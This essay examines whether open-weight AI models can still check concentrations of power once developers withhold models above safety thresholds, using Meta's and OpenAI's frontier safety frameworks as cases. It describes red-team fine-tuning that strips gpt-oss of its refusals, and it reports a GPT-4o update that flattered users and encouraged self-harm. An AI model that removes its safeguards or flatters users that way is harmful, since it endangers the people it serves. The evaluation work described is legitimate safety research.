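# Whether open-weight AI can still check power once models become too dangerous to release

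## How open weights are meant to check power, and why the check may stop

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer sets them by training the model on a very large body of examples. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, reports that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

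Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, if at all. Some owners offer only a chat application, some let programmers send requests from their own software, and some let customers train the model a little further under supervision. Most downloadable models come without their training code and data, so specialists prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source".

Supporters of open weights often argue that widely available models limit the power of those who own the strongest ones. According to a newer argument, this limit fails at the highest levels of capability, because developers' own safety policies lead them to withhold the most dangerous models from everyone else while continuing to use those models themselves.

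### What a download allows

A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, set out the practical difference that holding a model's weights makes. The holder can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or merge it with other models, all with far fewer resources than the original training took. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in favour of open release. The holder can also run the model on a private machine, so the developer never sees the questions or the answers.

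The remaining difference is that nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, a developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access, and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. A safety specialist sees the controls as protections, but a ministry or hospital that has built its work around the model may see them as power the supplier holds over it.

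Release is also irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million monthly downloads at the time of writing. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else has stored. The French company Mistral once distributed a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

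A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them but can still publish withheld weights later, so a cautious developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is has reason to wait. Yet open weights' ability to check the developer's power also depends on release being irreversible. If the developer could recall every copy, users would depend on it as much as paying customers do.

### Three routes from open weights to limited power

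Open weights are meant to check economic power through competition. When a free model is nearly as good as a paid one, the paid model's owner cannot charge much above cost. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson says he would readily pay ten times today's prices, and that a few firms could collect the difference if they faced no free alternative.

This effect may be limited. NTIA judged in 2024 that open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models much, because computing power remains scarce. One company expected to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also warned that established companies might use the open ecosystem to entrench themselves. Open weights seem to do more to hold down the price of existing models than to bring in new developers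 of frontier models.

Independence from a provider matters most to those who could never train their own model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52. An organisation elsewhere can download a smaller open-weight model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language and law. Konwinski (2026) gives another reason for independence in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, arguing that an institution that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as the technology's governor, however good its intentions. But this independence extends only to the model already downloaded. As that model ages, the user still needs somebody to train and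 publish a newer one.

Open weights are also meant to check power by letting people defend themselves. Howard (2023) made this case early and forcefully in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which opposed proposals to license the development of frontier models. He argued that people with the full model have an enormous advantage over people with a restricted service, and that groups with such access could become more powerful than any state. He wanted everyone to have the full model because he thought most people would use it to create and protect, and a whole society searching for threats would find more of them than a few employees of one firm. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that supporters still argue that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless and good people can use it to defend themselves.

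Some of these routes tolerate more lag than others, where lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. A year-old free model can still hold down prices for routine work and run a city's paperwork without a foreign provider. Lag is a bigger problem for a defender whose attacker has a much better model. Weaker tools may suffice where defence takes few resources, but Bengio and colleagues find the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI uncertain. A gap between the best closed and open models therefore probably does the most damage to defence, the route that bears most directly on whether one party can overpower the others.

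### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Since 2023 many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what they do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and highly autonomous behaviour.

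They are built around if-then commitments. For example, a developer might state that if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use biological weapons, then the developer will add stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The condition concerns uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful task, compared with the other tools available. A condition that forbids or restricts the release of a model or its weights sets a release threshold.

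A framework can rule out publishing a model's weights without mentioning them. A developer can monitor a model in real time only while it hosts the model, and it cannot protect the weights from theft if it also posts them publicly. A promise to monitor and protect models above some level is therefore, in practice, a promise not to publish their weights. Some companies restrict release explicitly. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, considers open release only at the lowest of its four risk levels. Meta's framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, rules out release one step before it requires the company to stop development.

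These commitments are mostly voluntary and loosely specified. Frameworks usually set no explicit numerical risk thresholds, and there is no standard external audit. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

### The argument in four premises

The argument also depends on the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or permanently outcompete all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He thought a single project was more likely to gain one if machine intelligence improved so fast after nearing the human level that the runner-up had no time to catch up.

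With that in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers withhold the weights of models above a release threshold.
2. A decisive advantage requires capabilities above that threshold.
3. Those who withhold a model keep using it themselves.
4. Nobody else publishes comparable weights in time.

Conclusion: the counterweight works only below the threshold, and is missing where someone could gain a decisive advantage.

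A developer can do all this in good faith, because there is a strong safety case for withholding weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, because inexpert attackers could then use them. A developer that agrees, withholds such weights and continues its work has done everything the first and third premises describe.

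If developers released even the models above their danger thresholds, rivals and critics would have the same models as the owners, and open weights would still check power at the highest levels of capability. But this would also allow the misuse that the thresholds are meant to prevent. Howard recommended roughly this approach, although he expected the protective uses to outweigh the misuse. Less drastically, developers might set their thresholds so high that they wouldn't restrict releases for some years. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post written for people worried about existential risk, advises them not to campaign against open releases at one dangerous level of capability, but holds that releases at higher levels would do net harm. People who accept thresholds in principle can therefore disagree a good deal about where to set them.

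The second premise relies on the abilities that confer power being hard to separate from those that enable misuse. A model that could break a major state's cyber defences could also help a criminal rob a bank, so it would cross a misuse threshold before it became that capable. This inference is plausible for military and cyber power but weaker for slower routes. A company might build a commanding position through distribution, data and large amounts of computing power, using models that no framework counts as dangerous. Publishing the weights would not remove that advantage, because it would come from the company's other resources. A developer's tests may also miss the abilities that matter most for power. The framework would then permit the release of a model that confers a great advantage, and whether anyone else received it would depend on the owner's commercial interest.

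A withheld model is one whose owner keeps its weights, and sometimes all access, from the public. Withholding creates an exclusive capability for open weights to balance only if the owner continues to develop and use the model internally, for research, coding or operations. Howard assumed this almost by definition, since at least some people in each organisation would have the full model. The frameworks also allow it when the condition for withholding a model comes before the condition for stopping development, as in Meta's case. A developer that has met only the first condition may use the model but not share it. How much power the developer gains depends on what it does with the model, which a release policy does not settle.

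**Nobody else in time.** The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model another company considers too dangerous to release. Developers who are behind can catch up in several ways, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Gomes doubts that restrictions in any single jurisdiction can contain the spread.

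Open models can check power in time only if their lag behind withheld models, *L*, is shorter than *T*, the time the holder of a withheld model needs to turn exclusive use into a position that rivals cannot undo. Estimates of *L* are rough; Casper and colleagues cite six to twelve months. Estimates that count from a model's public release leave out any months in which its developer was already using it. Nobody has measured *T*, and guesses differ according to whether one expects AI to speed up its own development. At present lags, the check would arrive in time if a decisive advantage took ten years to build, but not if it took four months.

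Access to comparable weights may also not give outsiders comparable power. Astral Codex Ten notes that outsiders can use an open-weight model but cannot improve it as a frontier laboratory could, because they lack the means to train at that scale. The leading laboratory keeps the means to train the next model.

Wide release can also help people who want to attack a state. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, will spread to competitors and eventually to open models, and argues that disrupting a state would then take fewer people. So if the fourth premise fails, the leading developer would lose its monopoly, but a seizure of power might not become less likely.

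The first and fourth premises also interact through marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, a second release of similar strength adds little risk, so other developers who reason this way may raise their thresholds and release their own models. NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk but cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Governments may instead restrict releases. Alexander expects the first serious AI-assisted attack to bring a ban on open-weight models, which would make the fourth premise true wherever governments could enforce it.

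### Insufficient is different from useless

Even if this argument holds, open weights can still limit some kinds of power, because most power over other people falls far short of world domination. A supplier can overcharge, read its customers' confidential material, change a product without warning or refuse to serve a country, and open models well below any release threshold can limit all of these. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which would close the top tier of models, keeps its two lower tiers partly for these benefits.

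If all four premises hold, open weights are not enough to check power at the frontier. CSET made a milder claim before most frameworks existed, writing that open weights "alone do not guarantee" a more balanced distribution of power in the industry, because money, chips and expertise also matter. The newer argument adds that safety policy keeps the best models from being openly released, so even a rival with plenty of chips would have to train its own.

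People can accept that conclusion and still disagree about policy. Howard would take it as a reason to publish everything. Someone who fears engineered pandemics more than monopolies can accept the same four premises but favor keeping the weights unreleased and finding another way to constrain the people who hold them.

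## Meta's framework and its move away from open frontier models

Meta became known in AI for Llama, a series of open-weight models. In February 2025 it published a rule for when a model becomes too dangerous to release, and in April 2026 it launched its strongest model so far without publishing the weights. The rule would probably have blocked an open release of that model, but nothing in Meta's documents shows that this is why Meta kept it closed, so this is not a clear case of a developer withholding weights because of a release threshold.

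### Outcomes, scenarios and levels

Under version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, adopted in February 2025, Meta (2025) first lists catastrophes it wants to prevent, then describes threat scenarios that could cause each one, and then tests whether a model would help someone carry out a scenario. An outcome makes the list only if Meta can simulate a path to it, it would be catastrophic, existing tools cannot already produce it, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

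Six outcomes qualified. Three involve cyberattacks or fraud: an automated break-in at a company with best-practice defences, automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, and scams large enough to do widespread economic damage. The other three are the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new biological weapons. The list does not include concentration of power, and it mentions automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other abilities.

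Meta sorts models into three levels. It revised them in April 2026, in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Release. | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only after mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
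| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop only with mitigations. |

Meta does not release a model's weights if it rates the model's risk as High, a rating that depends on whether the model provides "significant uplift." In 2025, Meta did not set a numerical threshold for that uplift, saying the science of evaluation could not yet support one. Experts advise on the rating, and senior managers make the final assessment.

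Neither version of the framework has a separate level for publishing weights. Instead, Meta judges the risk that remains after mitigations for the form of release it is considering, whether hosting the model or publishing it. For an open release, it can count only safeguards that survive retraining.

### Two scenarios taken through the levels

In one of the 2025 cyber scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software, either quickly or at far below black-market prices. A team of human experts would need a month or more to find these flaws. A model that explains known types of flaw and writes ordinary code gives an attacker little help with this, so Meta would rate it moderate and could publish it. A model that identifies promising weak points in a large body of code and drafts much of the attack, but still needs an expert to complete it, provides significant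 uplift. Meta would rate that model high and keep its weights closed. If a model could carry out the whole attack, and the attack would not happen without it, Meta would rate it critical and pause its development.

The 2026 version sets numerical thresholds for part of this. Testers begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a vulnerability to find a hidden piece of text. A model that succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, is rated moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta won't deploy it until it has faced harder tests. Completing a realistic attack across a company-sized network without setting off any alarms would confirm the high rating, as would writing working code that exploits a critical flaw in widely used software. If Meta is considering an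 open release, testers must also train the model further on the dangerous task, as an attacker with the weights could.

In one biology scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill reliably carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta can measure uplift by giving one group the model and comparing its performance with that of a group that has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the first group does no better, the model is moderate risk. If it does much better on the key steps but still cannot complete the protocols, the model is high risk and Meta keeps the weights closed.

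If the group succeeds, and would have failed without this model, the model is critical. Under the 2025 version, Meta would then pause development and look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe, such as access to restricted materials. If it found one, it would write a new threat scenario that covers the barrier and rate the model again. The rating could drop back to high, and development could then resume, though the weights would stay closed.

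### A bar that few models would meet

Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. One objection is that almost no model would qualify. If two companies have equally capable models, an attacker could use either, so neither is essential. A developer a few months behind the leader could therefore never reach the critical level, and the leader would remain at that level only until another company caught up. The test is the strictest form of marginal-risk reasoning, and it places the fewest demands on companies that publish weights from just behind the frontier.

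The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to the rule on when Meta must stop development. It applies less to the rule on weights, which in 2025 took only significant uplift to trigger. A milder version of the problem affects that rule too. The comparison group in an uplift study can use existing AI models, so a rival's release can reduce the uplift Meta measures without making Meta's new model any less dangerous.

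The 2026 revision closes some of this gap. Meta now asks mainly whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, so the model need only be a material factor. An outcome now counts as a new danger if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so other companies' models no longer count as existing tools. But in an uplift study, as Meta defines it, the comparison group still has access to existing AI models. In its change log, Meta presents "substantially contribute" as a replacement for "uniquely enable" at both the high and the critical level. The old test at the high level was already significant uplift, so the change there is smaller than Meta implies.

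### What the revision loosened

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a post of 8 April 2026, Meta called the new framework "more rigorous". It is more rigorous in several respects, since it adds the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, and commits Meta to publishing a report on each frontier release. But it also replaces the earlier framework's "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" and its "stop" with "develop with mitigations".

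These changes are less drastic than the new labels suggest, and I don't think Meta simply abandoned its old commitments. Under the 2025 version, staff already had to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and they could resume work on a critical model once they had found adequate safeguards.

The change to the rules on internal use matters more for the argument about power. The 2025 version limited access to a high-risk model to a core research team, so most of Meta could not use a model that was too dangerous to publish. The 2026 version calls for tighter controls on access to the weights but no longer limits use of the model to that team. Meta can therefore withhold the weights and still run the model throughout its business. It promises to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and to give the authorities summaries "as appropriate".

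Outside graders had already found this kind of discretion across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

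The marks reflect a demanding standard applied to a young field. They also measure whether a company has written a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Still, some of the criticisms closely fit Meta's text. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can slip at every company at once when companies measure risk relative to competitors, and Meta's "uniquely enable" test has this weakness. Only Anthropic, G42, Cohere and Microsoft earned any credit for having a dedicated executive risk officer.

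Meta's revision addressed some of these complaints four months later. It makes the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for decisions and adds protections for whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues had also complained that companies weakened commitments without explaining why. Meta now promises to justify every change, but its first change log lists the new thresholds without giving reasons.

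### From Llama to Muse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for open models in a July 2024 essay. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced its closed rivals, and argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business. In its 2025 framework, Meta still said it intended to keep releasing models openly, and it released Llama 4 that April.

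By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious. He wrote that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He also told investors that some models had become too large for most outsiders to run, and wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta spent nine months rebuilding its AI development from the ground up before launching Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The model powered the Meta AI assistant, but outsiders could not download it, and at first developers could not connect their own software to it either. Meta had adopted its revised framework on 7 April, the day before the launch. The revision dropped the statement that Meta intended to keep releasing models openly, though it still described the benefits of sharing weights when the framework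 allows it.

### Whether the threshold closed Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that Muse Spark met the high threshold for chemical and biological risks before safeguards were applied. The model's biological knowledge and ability to troubleshoot laboratory work were well above the level of human experts, and Meta could not rule out that a version without safeguards would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta rated cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower.

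Meta then added safeguards and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. The model refused or answered safely in 98% of cases on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons work. The framework requires at least 80%. Meta also monitors users over time for signs of a persistent threat. These measures suit a service that Meta controls. The framework lists fine-tuning a model to stop refusing among the techniques testers may use. To publish Muse Spark's weights in April, Meta would have needed safeguards that still worked after such fine-tuning, and it reported none.

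So the threshold was probably enough to keep the weights closed, but it may not have been Meta's reason for doing so. Meta did not test the model against malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. Its framework requires staff to name the planned form of release at the start, with tougher tests for an open release. The simplest explanation is that Meta had decided on a closed release before the final tests. Early versions of the model might also have shown high risk and led Meta to drop a plan to publish the weights. The report is consistent with this, but it mentions no such plan.

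The report also contains a result that weakens the safety case for withholding Muse Spark. Meta tested it and three unnamed open-source models on the hardest steps of an attack. The best of the three scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3 against 66.7), higher on biological threats (56.3 against 50.0), and the same on operational execution (92.0). On these tests, a model that anyone could download was already about as dangerous as the one Meta kept closed. Under a strict marginal-risk test, Meta might have argued for release. It rated Muse Spark high anyway, which suggests that the new wording affects its ratings.

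Meta's next release shows how little a high risk rating interferes with business. In July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 with safeguards and now let outside developers build on the model through its servers. Before safeguards, the model was again rated high for chemical and biological risks, and this time Meta could not rule out a high rating for cybersecurity, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The model's score on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. It remained far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the harder CyScenarioBench, where it solved 0.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 26%.

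Muse Spark also bears on the premise that a decisive advantage requires abilities above the release threshold. The model reached the high risk level in biology, but Meta judged it too limited to speed up AI development beyond what the company could evaluate. It crossed the misuse threshold while still well short of any ability likely to let its owner overpower rivals. Safety justified withholding the weights, but doing so gave Meta nothing close to a decisive advantage, since several competitors had stronger models.

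### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models that can run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). He argued that a small number of companies or institutions should not control superintelligence, and that open-source AI can prevent such centralisation, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. He had first made this counterweight argument two years earlier. Meta had also signed a letter in July supporting American open-weight models.

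Glimmer does little to test Meta's 2026 framework, which applies mainly to models that are likely to be more capable than existing ones in a dangerous area, or at least as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous. Glimmer probably meets neither condition. It has 30 billion parameters (individual weights), and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it 35 on an index of general ability, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's best model at the time.

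Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 itself, within a few weeks according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). This promise is the best evidence that the threshold alone does not explain Meta's choices. Between April and July, the Muse Spark models became more capable in the areas Meta tests, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk in a second area. Meta still became more willing to publish weights, which we would not expect if danger alone decided the matter.

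Commercial conditions may explain the change better. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes growing demand for open weights among businesses worried about AI bills and recent security incidents, with Chinese start-ups in the lead. Zuckerberg asked for looser American rules on training data so that domestic open models could compete. Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and had something to gain from being the main American supplier of open models. It is also possible that Zuckerberg believes the argument about centralisation, and that the closed Muse Spark was a departure from his usual view.

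To publish Muse Spark 1.2 under its own framework, Meta would have to show either that the model rates below high risk without safeguards or that its safeguards still work after hostile retraining. Meta would largely make that judgement itself. The Straits Times reports that Meta plans to have its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, which would partly separate that decision from the people selling the product. It also reports that the US government told developers in August that it would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests.

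Glimmer by itself does little to check power. It gives people a capable private assistant under a permissive licence, which saves them money and makes them less dependent on AI companies. But it scores just below Qwen3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size that scores 38 on the same index. When Glimmer launched, Meta's best model was still available only through Meta.

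## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the test for releasing weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models in about five years. Meta seems to have settled on a closed release of Muse Spark before the model's final tests, so its threshold may never have affected a decision. OpenAI, by contrast, tested gpt-oss with an open release in mind and then published the tests, so outsiders can follow much of its reasoning.

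The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one came close to the company's closed o4-mini on general tests and nearly matched the stronger o3 on health questions. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the open model as "complementary" to the company's other products.

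### The "High" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model is "High" in a category if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model or continues developing a Critical one.

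In biology, a model rates High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot reduce the measured uplift, whereas it can under Meta's framework.

A High rating also requires strong security controls, which in practice rule out publishing the weights. OpenAI can still use the model internally, and if the High rating is for biology, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.

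### Training the model towards harm

Developers had usually judged the risk of releasing a model's weights by how often the model refused unsafe requests. This measures only the published version, which anyone with the weights can change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead made the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as it could and tested the result.

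The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who still could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity. They did not train a version for self-improvement because they thought the model was far below the High threshold there and a little more training would not close the gap.

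They compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Where possible, they also used scores from human experts.

| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42%, median expert | Every model scored lower |
| Correcting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4%, 80th-percentile expert | Every model scored lower |
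| Obscure practical knowledge of biology | 63%, 80th-percentile expert; 80%, experts' most common answers | Every model scored between the two |
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20%, experts | Retrained gpt-oss scored higher; the released version refused and scored about 0% |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None measured | Retrained gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3 |
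| Attacks on simulated networks | None measured | Every model scored 0% without help |

Retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and trailed it on the other biology tests that OpenAI ran for the paper. The model card reports o3 ahead on practical knowledge as well, but those results are for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference could easily be chance. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes recommendations to the company's leaders, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area.

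### What the scores leave open

That conclusion relied heavily on the protocol tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and points out that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on all but ProtocolQA of the four biology evaluations. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed, and added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short of the experts.

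OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Readers therefore cannot tell from gpt-oss's published results whether the model passed OpenAI's test.

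The outside review was useful but narrow. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 business days, and acted on 11 of the recommendations. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI approved METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

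Some errors in the comparison made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. Other errors understated the risk. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR adds that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker exclude some plausible cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for honest purposes and publishes the result. Retraining methods will also improve while the weights stay available, and no test in August 2025 could fully anticipate those improvements.

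Extra cyber training barely improved gpt-oss's performance, which makes the cyber result the most reassuring one for this model. It is also the least reassuring for its successors, because most failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches. A better general-purpose model would make fewer of these mistakes even without training for hacking.

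### Two grounds for release

OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking it could release the weights. The model was below OpenAI's High threshold, which doesn't depend on what other models can do. It also added little to the biological capabilities of open models that people could already download, so its marginal risk was small.

These grounds can lead to different decisions. Suppose we could score dangerous capability from 0 to 100. The best open model scores 50, the absolute line is at 60, and a marginal rule lets a developer publish anything up to 3 points above the best open model. If each developer in turn uses the full allowance, the fourth release scores 62, which is allowed under the marginal rule but over the absolute line.

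| Release | Best open model beforehand | Most the marginal rule permits | Below the absolute line of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 53 | Yes |
| Second | 53 | 56 | Yes |
| Third | 56 | 59 | Yes |
| Fourth | 59 | 62 | No |

If the best open model starts at *B* and the allowance is *d*, the permitted level after *n* such releases is *B + nd*, which has no upper limit. One careless developer can also raise the level in a single step. If somebody publishes a model that scores 75, everyone else may release models that score up to 78. Each later developer can truthfully say that its release changed little.

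A developer that requires both grounds stops at the fourth release, while one that accepts either continues. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues warn that relying on the marginal ground alone could let a series of small steps take open models to High or even Critical capability. Still, the marginal ground makes some sense, because withholding a model that adds no risk protects nobody and deprives honest users of whatever the model does better.

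In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited their performance as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the open frontier. Within a few weeks, these two rival models had made the release easier to justify without any change to gpt-oss, although OpenAI's absolute ground for release did not depend on them.

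This ratchet partly helps those who want open weights to check power, because it lets cautious developers follow less cautious ones. A single defection can therefore lead to several strong open models. But under the marginal rule, developers compare a new model with those already open, not with the ones companies are withholding. They can use the rule to justify keeping up with the best open models, but not to justify closing a large gap with the best closed ones.

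### When a rival's conduct moves the line

A developer can also relax an absolute limit. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision at the time.

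The third condition reintroduces marginal risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, the extra harm from a second one may look small, so the condition is easiest to meet when the world has become more dangerous. The fourth condition is a stronger restraint, at least for open weights. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could loosen the controls on a model it hosts and still meet the condition. It would struggle to meet it if it published the weights of a High model, because an attacker can train away most safeguards in a downloaded model. The clause therefore seems more likely to loosen the rules for paying customers than to produce stronger open models.

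OpenAI would also judge whether all four conditions are met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues more broadly that the sections on safeguards include almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic loosened a different kind of promise in February 2026. It rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone while others of similar strength continue, the danger remains and the careful company loses influence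 over it. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so such a rule would not make anyone pause when competitive pressure is greatest.

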